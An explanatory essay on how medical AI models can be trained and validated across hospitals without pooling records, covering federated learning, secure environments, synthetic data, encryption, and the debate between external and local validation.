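The server averages the values that hospitals send back, counting each in proportion to the hospital's number of records. Suppose one hospital has 8,000 records and returns 0.40 for a particular model weight, while another has 2,000 records and returns 0.60. The server calculates (8,000 × 0.40 + 2,000 × 0.60) ÷ 10,000 = 0.44, whereas a plain average would be 0.50.

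This rule gives every patient equal weight, so a small hospital with unusual patients has little effect on the model. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to improve on the rule, using simulations with brain scans from 23 sites. Several of the best teams trained on only some of the sites in each round. This sped up training without reducing the model's accuracy, possibly because the small sites counted for more.

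In an early large demonstration during the Covid-19 pandemic, Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues trained a model called EXAM at 20 institutions on four continents (*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, 2021). EXAM used a chest X-ray, blood tests and vital signs from the emergency department to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. The project recruited its first institutions in March 2020 and released the model that October. The institutions supplied 16,148 cases in total. According to the paper's supplement, the largest site had 2,994 and the smallest had 24, so the largest had about 125 times as much influence on the model.

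Models trained at a single site had an average AUC of 0.795 on that site's held-back patients and 0.667 on patients from all the sites. The federated model reached 0.920. At three Massachusetts hospitals that had supplied no training data, its average AUC was 0.944 for predictions 24 hours ahead. But those hospitals shared an ethics board with five of the training hospitals, so this was an easier test than one in another country would have been. NVIDIA, which makes hardware and software for this kind of training, organised the study.

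Later evidence suggests that large hospitals gain less. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models using data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a small neural network but by only 0.002 for the much simpler logistic regression. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, so a large hospital may do a lot of work mainly for the benefit of others.

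### Sixteen cancer centres

The case for federated learning is stronger for rare diseases, because no single hospital has enough patients. Anal cancer, for example, makes up about 0.3% of all cancers. Theophanous and colleagues formed a consortium called atomCAT in 2021 to study it, and trained models on data from 1,428 patients at 14 centres who had received radiotherapy, usually with chemotherapy. They then tested the models on data from 277 patients at two other centres, one in Europe and one in Australia.

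The three models were Cox regressions, which estimate how much each factor, such as age or tumour size, raises or lowers a patient's risk over time. One model was for survival, one for control of the cancer in and around its original site, and one for freedom from distant spread. In each round, the centres sent coefficients and fitting errors to the server. The table gives each model's c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. The c-index is like an AUC for events that happen at different times.

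| Outcome | Federated model, 14 training centres | Federated model, each centre left out of training in turn | Federated model, two outside centres | Model from one centre, same two outside centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Local control | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| No distant spread | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The federated models did better at the outside centres than a model trained at a single centre, but that centre had only 210 patients, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more patients from the benefit of more varied ones. The outside test was also small, with 44 deaths, 32 local failures and 30 cases of distant spread among 277 patients. Each count is well below the 100 to 200 events that the rule of thumb requires, so the figure of 0.79 is quite uncertain. The predicted three-year rates generally matched the observed ones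 at both outside centres, but this check used only two risk groups per centre.

The consortium could not compare its models with one trained on pooled records, because data governance rules prevented pooling. For this kind of regression, the federated calculation is mathematically equivalent to the pooled one under a standard approximation, so the models should have lost little accuracy. This equivalence does not hold for neural networks such as EXAM.

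Although the records stayed in place, every centre needed approval from its own ethics board or an equivalent body to use them, and had to send the study's coordinator a copy of its data access approval. The Health Research Authority gave the British centres one central approval, but they still had to document their local ones. The boards waived patients' consent or decided that the study did not need it. The project saved the centres from negotiating contracts to exchange records, but 16 institutions still had to agree. The consortium published its results in March 2026, about five years after it formed.

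### Testing a finished model at several hospitals

External validation requires much less of a hospital than training does. In federated evaluation, the developer sends each hospital a finished model and a program that runs the test. The hospital puts its records into the required format, runs the model once and returns the results. EXAM's training took 200 rounds of exchange, whereas a test takes one. The hospital also doesn't need the computing power to train a model.

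Validation results are also easier to check before release than a model's weights. An AUC, a calibration table and a count of patients fit on one page. Delphi-2M, a disease prediction model that is small by current standards, has 2.2 million weights, and no privacy officer can tell by reading them what they reveal.

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* describes a platform that ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents in the competition that Zenk and colleagues organised. The models outlined brain tumours on MRI scans. Because clinicians could contribute scans without releasing them, the test was more than four times as large as an earlier competition's. The models worked well on average but failed at some institutions, which a test at two or three hospitals could easily have missed. Even the top-ranked model failed badly on individual patients. Zenk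 and colleagues concluded that such models may need adapting to each institution before wide use.

Which approvals are still needed depends on who the evaluation is for. An American hospital deciding whether to buy a model can test it as part of its health care operations, but a developer's study will probably need one of the research routes, even though the records stay in the hospital. Federated evaluation seems to suit Germany particularly well, because hospitals there can study their own records more easily than they can share them. The hospital and the developer still need a contract, but it concerns the software and the results. The developer also has to be willing to hand over its model.

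### Why the average AUC is not the pooled AUC

Combining the hospitals' results takes some care, because the average of their AUCs can differ from the AUC for all their patients pooled. For example, a model might give a sick patient at one hospital a risk of 40% and a well patient there 20%, while at another hospital it gives a sick patient 90% and a well patient 60%. Each hospital reports a perfect AUC of 1.0, so the average is also 1.0. Pooling the four patients gives four pairs of a sick and a well patient, and the model gets one pair wrong, because it scores the sick patient at the first hospital (40%) below the well patient at the second (60%). The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75.

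Hospitals can produce the pooled figure without sharing any individual's score. They agree on a list of thresholds, and each hospital reports how many sick patients and how many well patients scored above each threshold.

| Predicted risk above | First hospital | Second hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 sick, 0 well | 1 sick, 0 well | 1 sick, 0 well |
| 50% | 0 sick, 0 well | 1 sick, 1 well | 1 sick, 1 well |
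| 30% | 1 sick, 0 well | 1 sick, 1 well | 2 sick, 1 well |
| 10% | 1 sick, 1 well | 1 sick, 1 well | 2 sick, 2 well |

*Privacy-preserving AUC computation in distributed machine learning with PHT-meDIC* (De Arruda Botelho, Baykara and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for turning such totals into an AUC. For each row, the formula adds the number of sick patients to the number in the row above, then multiplies the sum by the increase in well patients since the row above. The row above the first counts as zero. The products are then added up and divided by twice the total number of sick patients times the total number of well patients. Here the products are 0, 2, 0 and 4, which add up to 6, and the divisor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the AUC is 0.75.

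A good report would include both figures. A doctor at the first hospital compares patients within that hospital, where the model ranks them perfectly. The pooled figure matters if anyone wants to use one threshold at every hospital. In this example, treating all patients above 50% would miss the sick patient at the first hospital.

Calibration is simpler to combine. For each band of predicted risk, hospitals can add up their patients, their predicted risks and the events that occurred. But a hospital may refuse to release counts for bands that contain very few patients. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* reports a calibration curve that overlapped with the curve from the pooled data wherever the sites could share all their data. The same study estimated the AUC by fitting a statistical curve instead of adding counts, and got 0.697 when the pooled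 data gave 0.679. An error of that size could hide a real difference between two hospitals.

### From Britain to Denmark

The largest recent test of this kind used Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained the model on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. The researchers then ran it, without changing its weights, on the national registry records of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80.

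The model's average AUC across diseases was 0.67 in Denmark. It was 0.69 when the researchers tested the model on later diagnoses of UK Biobank participants, most of whom had also supplied training data. The diseases it predicted well in Britain were mostly those it predicted well in Denmark.

The Danish records needed a lot of preparation. Diagnoses from before 1995 used an older coding system, so the researchers converted them with a published table. They also removed codes that did not occur in the British data. The registries had nothing on weight, smoking or drinking, so the model ran without that information. Any of these differences could account for the small drop in AUC, as could real differences between Danes and the British volunteers, who were richer and better educated than the British population as a whole.

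Researchers must apply to the Danish health authorities for access to these registry data and can use them only in secure environments. The analysis had to comply with the GDPR, Danish data protection law and the confidentiality rules of the national statistics office. It did not need ethics review, because Danish law does not require it for this kind of registry study.

### Secure processing environments

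A secure processing environment lets researchers run a model on records without downloading them. A researcher applies with a named project, and the organisation in charge checks both the researcher and the project. Once approved, the researcher logs in, uploads the model and runs it. Staff inspect each table or chart before it leaves, mainly for small counts that could identify one person. The project needs much the same approvals as it would for a copy of the data, but the hospital or national authority keeps control of the records and can see what the researcher did with them.

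OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing GP records, is stricter, because researchers never see the real records. They write their code using dummy data with the same structure. The platform then runs the code on the real records where the companies that supply GP software already store them, and keeps a public log of what it ran. Staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers can use only the programming tools the platform provides. These should be enough for a risk score that adds up a dozen items from a GP record, but a developer with a large neural network might have to rewrite it or find that it won't run.

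Computing power is often limited in such environments because the host has to supply the processors. Foresight, for example, relied on outside companies for its processors.

Output checks also make it hard to combine secure environments with federated learning. Fröhlich, Hansen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reality Check* that Finland requires researchers to analyse health data for secondary use in secure environments that model weights cannot enter or leave automatically. Finnish hospitals therefore cannot join an automated federated network. If staff took one working day to check each exchange, EXAM's 200 rounds would have taken most of a year. Federated evaluation would fit much better because it would need only two checks, one of the model on the way in and one of the results on the way out. The issue will affect more countries when the European Health Data Space makes secure environments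 compulsory for permit holders.

### Synthetic patients

A hospital can also train a generator, a model that produces invented patient records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Before giving the invented records to the developer, the hospital checks that none is too close a copy of a real one. It needs a legal basis for training the generator on real records, and in Europe it must also judge whether the invented records are anonymous. If they are, the developer can use them without further permission under data protection law.

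Training a model on synthetic records instead of real ones makes it somewhat less accurate. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate 400,000 synthetic life histories and trained a new model only on those. When tested on real UK Biobank participants, the new model had an average AUC of 0.74, three percentage points below the original. The synthetic histories were no more similar to Delphi-2M's training data than the histories of other real participants.

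A generator also reproduces the flaws in its data. Delphi-2M predicted that diseases recorded only in hospitals were on average ten times as common in people who already had a hospital record. People who have been in hospital do tend to be sicker, but some of the difference arises because UK Biobank lacked hospital data for some people. A developer who saw only the invented histories would find it very hard to tell these two causes apart.

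A test on synthetic patients cannot count as external validation. If the generator and the model were trained on data from the same hospital, the synthetic patients contain no information about any other. If the generator was trained on a second hospital's data, the test can still miss whatever the generator failed to learn. Suppose one scan in 200 at that hospital has a streak that makes the model miss tumours, and the generator does not reproduce it. The model would pass the synthetic test but fail on real patients. The only way to rule this out is to run the model on the hospital's real records, which makes the synthetic result unnecessary. Shmatko and colleagues likewise tested their synthetically trained model on real people. Synthetic patients are still useful for checking that the software runs before a developer asks a hospital for staff time.

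### Computing on encrypted records

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, a simple code might replace each number with 2 raised to that power, so 3 becomes 2³, or 8, and 4 becomes 2⁴, or 16. A computer given only the coded numbers can multiply them to get 128. Since 128 is 2⁷, anyone who knows the code can decode the result as 7, the sum of 3 and 4. This code is easy to break, so real schemes use enormous numbers and add randomness.

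De Arruda Botelho and colleagues used such a scheme to calculate a pooled AUC. Each site encrypts its patients' outcomes and disguises their scores without changing their order. A separate computer sorts the scores and adds up the encrypted outcomes, and the sites finish the calculation. On about 1,000 held-out HIV samples split between three simulated sites, the exact method took 39 seconds. A faster version with 100 fixed thresholds took 26 seconds, and its AUC was off by 0.004. The data stay private only if the separate computer doesn't collude with any site, since together they could decrypt everything. The sites also work one after another, so the calculation stops if one goes offline.

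Training is much harder, because the encryption scheme can only add and multiply. Developers must replace a neural network's more complicated functions with approximations, and must refresh the encrypted numbers after a limited number of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained this way on intensive care data with 39 variables over 48 time steps. Each training iteration took about a minute, so a thousand would take about 17 hours. On one dataset, encrypted training gave an AUC of 0.848 and ordinary training gave 0.840, so the approximations did not noticeably reduce performance. But the data came from public research databases, so no hospital's security or legal staff had to approve the system.

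The GDPR and the American rule on bulk data can both still apply to encrypted records, so encryption does not settle the legal questions either. For external validation, encryption is probably most practical for small tasks, such as hiding the counts that a hospital would otherwise refuse to release.

### Coding, staff, hidden errors and the law

None of these methods makes records from different hospitals compatible. A model built for American units treats a creatinine result of 2.1 as a sign of damaged kidneys, but a European hospital would record the same result as 186. A developer who can see the file will notice the problem in minutes, but one who receives only an AUC may conclude that the model doesn't work in Europe.

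The atomCAT centres dealt with this by agreeing on a data dictionary that defined every item, and each centre spot-checked its own extract. They still had to leave out HIV and HPV status, which matter in anal cancer, because too many centres recorded them inconsistently or not at all. Hospitals can convert their records to a common format such as OMOP, but Fröhlich and colleagues describe the conversion as complex, slow and prone to error. It can also lose details that only one country or hospital collects.

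When the model is sent to the data, the hospital's own staff must do the work that the developer's analysts would have done on a shared copy. They have to extract the records, install the software and fix it when it fails. For federated learning, the hospital may also have to open ports in its firewall and place a server in a separate part of its network, which its security staff may not want to do. A small hospital with no data team can sign a data use agreement more easily than it can do all this. Federated methods could therefore leave out the hospitals that are already missing from the training data, unless developers or governments pay for the work.

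The most serious scientific objection is that developers cannot look at the model's mistakes. At most sites, Dayan and colleagues could not analyse why EXAM failed. They could do so at the largest of the three outside hospitals, and found that two patients whom the model had wrongly cleared had missing data, and that one of them had also moved during the X-ray. An analyst with a shared dataset can follow up a problem the same afternoon, but in a federated test each new question may need new code, another run at every hospital and another check of the results.

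Careful planning can reduce this problem. The test program can report errors separately by age, sex, scanner and amount of missing data from the start, if the groups are large enough to release. Hospital staff can also open the full record and see what happened to the patient, which a developer with a de-identified copy cannot do. Theophanous and colleagues found that keeping the data at each centre made it easier to check individual cases. But a doctor needs to have time to check them.

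The legal status of these arrangements is also less clear than their supporters suggest. Even if the model itself contains no personal data, the developer may have duties towards the patients in the test. The EU's highest court has held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for personal data it never has access to. A developer that designs a test and chooses which patients to include might therefore share responsibility with the hospital under the GDPR.

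Fröhlich and colleagues, some of whom work for drug and device companies, estimate that meeting all the legal and ethical requirements for research on European health data can easily take one to two years. They think decentralised projects cannot currently avoid these procedures. In January 2025 they found eight EU-funded health projects that listed federated learning among their aims, and only two had finished.

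## Whether models need testing at other hospitals, or only at their own

Supporters of easier sharing and supporters of federated testing agree that developers should test a model at other hospitals before doctors rely on it. Some researchers disagree and want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and again at intervals, an approach called recurring local validation. If they are right, developers would still want outside records for training but would need far fewer for testing.

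### How often anyone tests elsewhere

*Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2019) examined 516 studies, published between January and mid-August 2018, of AI for diagnosis from medical images. Only 31 (6%) included an external test.

Later reviews mostly report higher rates of external testing, but the rates vary widely by field. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* found external tests in 69 of 91 brain imaging studies (76%), and two-thirds of the studies in that field used data from several centres. The figure was 9 of 29 in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* and 11 of 40 in *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*. About a third of the intensive-care studies in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney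 injury* had an external test, mostly on public databases. In *From promise to practice*, Fotis, Lalwani and colleagues (2025) reported external tests in fewer than 20% of more than 220 validation studies in abdominal radiology. The lowest rate was in dental imaging, with 2 of 61 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. The reviews selected studies in different ways, so these figures can't show how fast practice is improving.

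Many published models never become products. For those that do, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind the AI devices it allows on the market. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the summaries of 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. For 93 of them, the public record did not show whether the company had tested at more than one site.

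In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 1,227 summaries from 1995 to July 2025. On the 130 older devices, the model agreed with human readers about multi-site testing 86% of the time. The share of summaries that mentioned several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, but the share with a prospective test, in which researchers collect new data instead of using old records, stayed at about 10%.

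A test at several sites is not necessarily external. A company could test its model on held-back patients from the same five hospitals that supplied its training data and truthfully report a multi-site test. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found test locations for only 127 of 691 devices, with a median of four sites. However, the public summaries of FDA submissions leave out a lot, because a full submission often runs to hundreds of pages.

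Some devices reach the market without any clinical study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%), said there was none for 218 (24%), and gave no information for the rest. About 97% of the devices used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The route does not always require clinical testing.

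Evidence that devices help patients is even rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival or serious illness. More external validation would not provide this evidence, because it measures a model's accuracy, not whether patients do better when doctors use it.

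Clinical testing may still help keep bad products off the market. In an analysis they call exploratory, Li and colleagues found that devices with a clinical test in their summary had their first report of a malfunction or injury at less than half the rate of other devices. However, careful companies may both test more and build better devices, and hospitals do not report every problem.

### What external tests find

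Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the NIH's own hospital, Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the first two, separately and together. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on X-rays from another institution than on new ones from the institutions that supplied its training data. The network trained on both sets had the highest AUC on new X-rays from the same sources, 0.931, but reached only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

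Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and about 1% of those from NIH, the two training hospitals. Labelling every Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia and every NIH X-ray as clear would have achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so it could use this shortcut, which did not work in Indiana. Adding a second hospital to the training data made the internal result look better, but the model did not perform as well elsewhere.

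The best-known failure of a model already in use is that of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic supplied to hospitals across the United States. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) ran the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external tests.

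Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas the second is trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Part of the improvement may come from differences in how researchers define sepsis and score the predictions. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms.

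Two famous failures do not show how models usually perform at other hospitals. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms that read medical images, using measures that run from 0 to 1.

| Change at the outside hospital | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 16 | 19% |
| Loss of less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
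| Loss of 0.05 to just under 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

About half of the algorithms therefore lost little or no performance, while a quarter lost a lot. Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with the size of the loss. A hospital cannot tell from a developer's paper which group a model belongs to, so someone has to test it.

Later reviews also found small average losses but widely varying results. In 77 studies that *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare, performance fell by 6% on average, but the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The lupus models caught 92% of cases in studies with only internal tests and 90% in studies with external ones. However, the external results varied so much that a similar study in a new setting could find anything from 32% to 99%. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a voice-analysis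 model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings and a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose slightly at a hospital in Jammu, India.

A model may perform worse on outside data partly because of which patients are in the test. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data their developers had used and 0.64 elsewhere. The outside patients came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit people with similar risks, who are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the external figure to 0.68, so the similarity of the trial patients accounted for about a third of the apparent loss.

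Large recent models may lose less accuracy in new settings, but there is little evidence yet. Delphi-2M's average AUC was only 0.02 lower in Denmark than in Britain, but that was one model in one rich country with excellent registries. Published results from external tests in general may be too favourable, because researchers can choose which outside dataset to use and whether to publish. Van Calster and colleagues worry that journals encourage this by requiring an external test in every paper that introduces a model.

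### The case for testing locally instead

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued that recurring local validation should replace external validation. A hospital needs to know whether a model works on its own patients now, and a test in another city three years ago cannot establish that. Researchers often choose external datasets for their availability rather than for their patients' resemblance to those on whom doctors will use the model. The heavy reliance on one Boston database in intensive care research supports this complaint.

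The argument is strongest for models with operational inputs, meaning information about how a hospital delivers care. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. They would question how it could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients, treatments and records differ so much. They think such a model should fit the hospital that uses it, and they see Epic's move to adjust its sepsis model locally as an admission that a universal model was the wrong aim.

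A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with it. Suppose two hospitals run the same sepsis model with the same accuracy, but one sends a nurse to the bedside within ten minutes of an alert and the other leaves alerts unanswered. An external test of accuracy cannot detect this difference, but a hospital can by studying its own use of the model.

The hospital would first run the model on its own past records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", with its predictions for current patients hidden from staff, and analysts would later compare those predictions with what happened. The developer would use the results to adjust the model before the hospital started using it, and testing would continue for as long as the model was in use. Software companies already monitor and retrain their models this way. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in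 context*, also argue for local evaluation.

Local validation would avoid many access problems, because the hospital would not have to share its records. American and German law both make such a test easier than sharing the records for an outside study.

Some of the best evidence for this position comes from Van Calster and colleagues, who describe a model for predicting death from Covid-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths there could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly twice the number predicted. Even after such a large external test, the next hospital could not know whether to trust the model's risk estimates.

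A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. Researchers built several models to predict kidney injury from the 2003 records of American veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance until 2012. The AUCs stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Testing the models only in 2003 would not have revealed this, no matter how many hospitals were included.

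Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever validated once and for all. Like Youssef and colleagues, they recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. But they also want more tests at many sites, because only these can show how much a model's performance varies. The two approaches are hard to separate. The Michigan sepsis study, for example, was both an external test, since Epic had built the model elsewhere, and a local test, since the hospital used its own patients. Nobody had to send Michigan any records, and other hospitals could learn from the result because the researchers published it.

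### What a small hospital can find out alone

Local validation works only if a hospital has enough patients. Suppose a model predicts a complication that affects 2% of admissions, and a test gives an AUC of 0.75. The table shows the 95% interval, roughly the range of true AUCs consistent with that result.

| Admissions tested | Patients with the complication | 95% interval for the AUC |
|---|---|---|
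| 1,000 | 20 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

When a complication is rare, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many patients have it. For an AUC near 0.75, the margin on each side is about:

0.56 ÷ √(number of patients with the complication)

With 100 such patients, the margin is 0.56 ÷ 10, or about 0.06. Halving it takes four times as many patients.

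A hospital that tests 1,000 admissions therefore cannot tell a poor model, with an AUC of 0.63, from a very good one, with an AUC of 0.87. It could also miss a serious loss of accuracy. Suppose the developer reported an AUC of 0.80 and the local test gives 0.70, a drop as large as those in the worst quarter of the algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed. With 20 cases, the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.83, so the model might still be as good as the developer reported. With 100 cases, it runs from 0.64 to 0.76, and the hospital can be fairly sure that the model performs worse there than reported. The hospital would need about 250 cases, or 12,500 admissions, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop of 0.05.

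Waiting for more patients does not solve the problem. A hospital with 1,000 relevant admissions a year would take five years to see 100 cases. In that time doctors may change their treatments and the laboratory may replace its equipment, so the result would average the model's performance before and after the changes that repeated testing is supposed to detect.

Large hospitals can also have too few patients from some groups to measure how well a model works for them. Wu and colleagues trained three models to detect a collapsed lung, each on X-rays from a different American hospital, and tested all three on patients in Boston. The gap in AUC between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained in Boston, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. A hospital that sees few Black patients could not measure such a gap from its own records, even if it repeated the test many times.

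But a small hospital can detect large calibration errors, and these are common. Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration usually varies more than ranking does, both between places and over time. With the error EuroSCORE later showed, a hospital would see 28 deaths in 1,000 heart operations where the model predicted 76, a gap far too large to be due to chance. A model is also easier to test when the outcome is common. If 20% of patients have the outcome, 1,000 admissions are enough to put an AUC of 0.75 between 0.71 and 0.79.

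A local test is also more useful when the hospital knows how the model performed elsewhere. A new hospital could expect the Covid-19 model to score between 0.63 and 0.87, which happens to match the interval from a local test with 20 cases. If a hospital had both kinds of evidence about one model and they roughly agreed, combining them would narrow the range to about 0.67 to 0.85, which is still wide.

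### Who pays, and what comes before the sale

Developers or research funders pay most of the cost of external validation, while local validation moves much of the cost to hospitals. Suppose a hospital uses 15 models and each test takes an analyst three weeks. Testing every model once a year would take 45 weeks, almost a full-time job, not counting the time needed to investigate bad results. A university hospital might be able to afford this, but a small hospital often could not, and its tests would also be the least informative.

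*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* urges hospitals to test Epic's model locally but notes that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without local testing. A hospital could make the vendor pay for the test, but the vendor would then have a strong interest in the result. Vendors also have little reason to volunteer. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not they improve patients' health.

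Relying on local tests alone would also waste effort. If 300 hospitals bought the same flawed model, each would have to find the flaw for itself, and the smallest might never find it. If the results of one good external test were published before the sale, all 300 could learn of the flaw from them.

Regulators cannot wait for local tests, because they decide whether a company may sell a model before most hospitals have tried it. The best available substitute is a test at a varied group of other hospitals. Wu and colleagues want the FDA to make such tests standard and to require monitoring after the sale.

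A model that changes at each hospital further complicates the regulator's job, because nobody can review hundreds of local versions one by one. The FDA's 2024 guidance on planned changes, which Li and colleagues describe, lets a company specify updates in advance instead of applying again for each one. In principle, a regulator could use such a plan to approve a method of local retraining, but the company would still have to show that the method works at more than one hospital.

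For rare diseases, local validation is often impossible. If a disease affects one admission in 2,000, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year needs ten years to collect 100 cases. In the anal cancer study, even the two outside centres combined had too few deaths for a precise result.

A model that has learned the wrong thing can also pass a local test. The hip-fracture model that relied on scanner type and the urgency of the order would do well at its own hospital as long as staff kept sending the same kinds of patients to the same machines. This risk is greatest when a developer retrains a model at each hospital, because the test patients then come from the same source as the training data. The second Epic model's inputs include drugs staff have given, so a local version might partly learn which patients doctors already suspect of sepsis, and score well without giving doctors much warning.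 A test at a hospital with different practices would be more likely to expose this.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Whether the model has merely memorised its training cases | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External test at one hospital | Whether the model works in one new place | How much its accuracy varies between places |
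| External test at many hospitals | Typical accuracy, the spread between hospitals, and results for rare diseases and small groups | Accuracy at a particular new hospital, or next year |
| Local test on past records | Large errors at the hospital that will use the model, especially in calibration | Smaller losses, unless the hospital has many cases |
| Silent mode | Whether the model works with live data and current patients | What staff will do with its predictions |
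| Repeated local tests | Whether performance is getting worse | Whether other hospitals have the same problem |
| Clinical trial | Whether patients do better when staff use the model | Whether the benefit will last or occur elsewhere |

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes that the tests a model needs should depend on where it will be used and how much harm its errors could do. A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may be able to establish the model's accuracy with local tests, including a period in silent mode. A model meant for many hospitals needs to be tested across hospitals.

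On this approach, a company that sells to 300 hospitals would not need records from all of them. For a complication that affects 2% of patients, ten varied hospitals with 5,000 admissions each would supply 1,000 cases. That is enough to estimate the overall AUC to within about 0.02 and to detect an AUC that is 0.10 lower at any one hospital. The ten hospitals could run the test through federated evaluation. Each of the other 290 would then need to check the model's calibration on its own patients, and even a small hospital can detect large errors.

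## How much of the delay and cost comes from privacy rules

Ten varied hospitals could test a model well enough for hundreds of buyers, but all ten have to agree first. The wait has several causes, which people who blame privacy law often treat as one. The law itself takes up some of the time, and hospitals add more by being more careful than it requires. The remaining delays, such as waiting for an analyst or reconciling two hospitals' codes, would continue without privacy rules. In the few projects that timed the steps, legal requirements seem to explain less than half of the delay, although they sometimes determine whether a study happens at all.

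### How long access takes

The most detailed recent timings come from five NHS hospitals in England and Wales that agreed to use an AI tool for finding spinal fractures on CT scans. Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, followed the project from April 2022. The hospitals had funding and completed paperwork to copy from an Oxford hospital that had used the tool since 2018, advantages that most studies lack. Four of them still needed 17 to 20 months to analyse their first scan, and the fifth withdrew.

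The four hospitals waited a combined 76 months, 35 for privacy and security sign-off and 41 between sign-off and the first scan. Even the 35 months overstate the effect of privacy law, because the reviewers also asked about funding, clinical risk and legal liability. Each hospital had one contact for these reviews, often with no cover for holidays or illness. At the hospital that withdrew, staff spent 12 months corresponding about whether the project was research or ordinary care, then raised concerns about indemnity and procurement that no other hospital had.

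The technical work also brought unexpected costs and delays. The project had estimated £6,110 for server space and setup, but one hospital's outside radiology contractor held up the work until it received £20,000, and another hospital paid £15,000. At one site the system forwarded more than 100 copies of the same scan, and the cause was still unknown after 12 weeks of troubleshooting. These hospitals were installing a tool for patient care rather than validating one, but a hospital that tests a developer's model on its own scans needs much of the same equipment and many of the same approvals.

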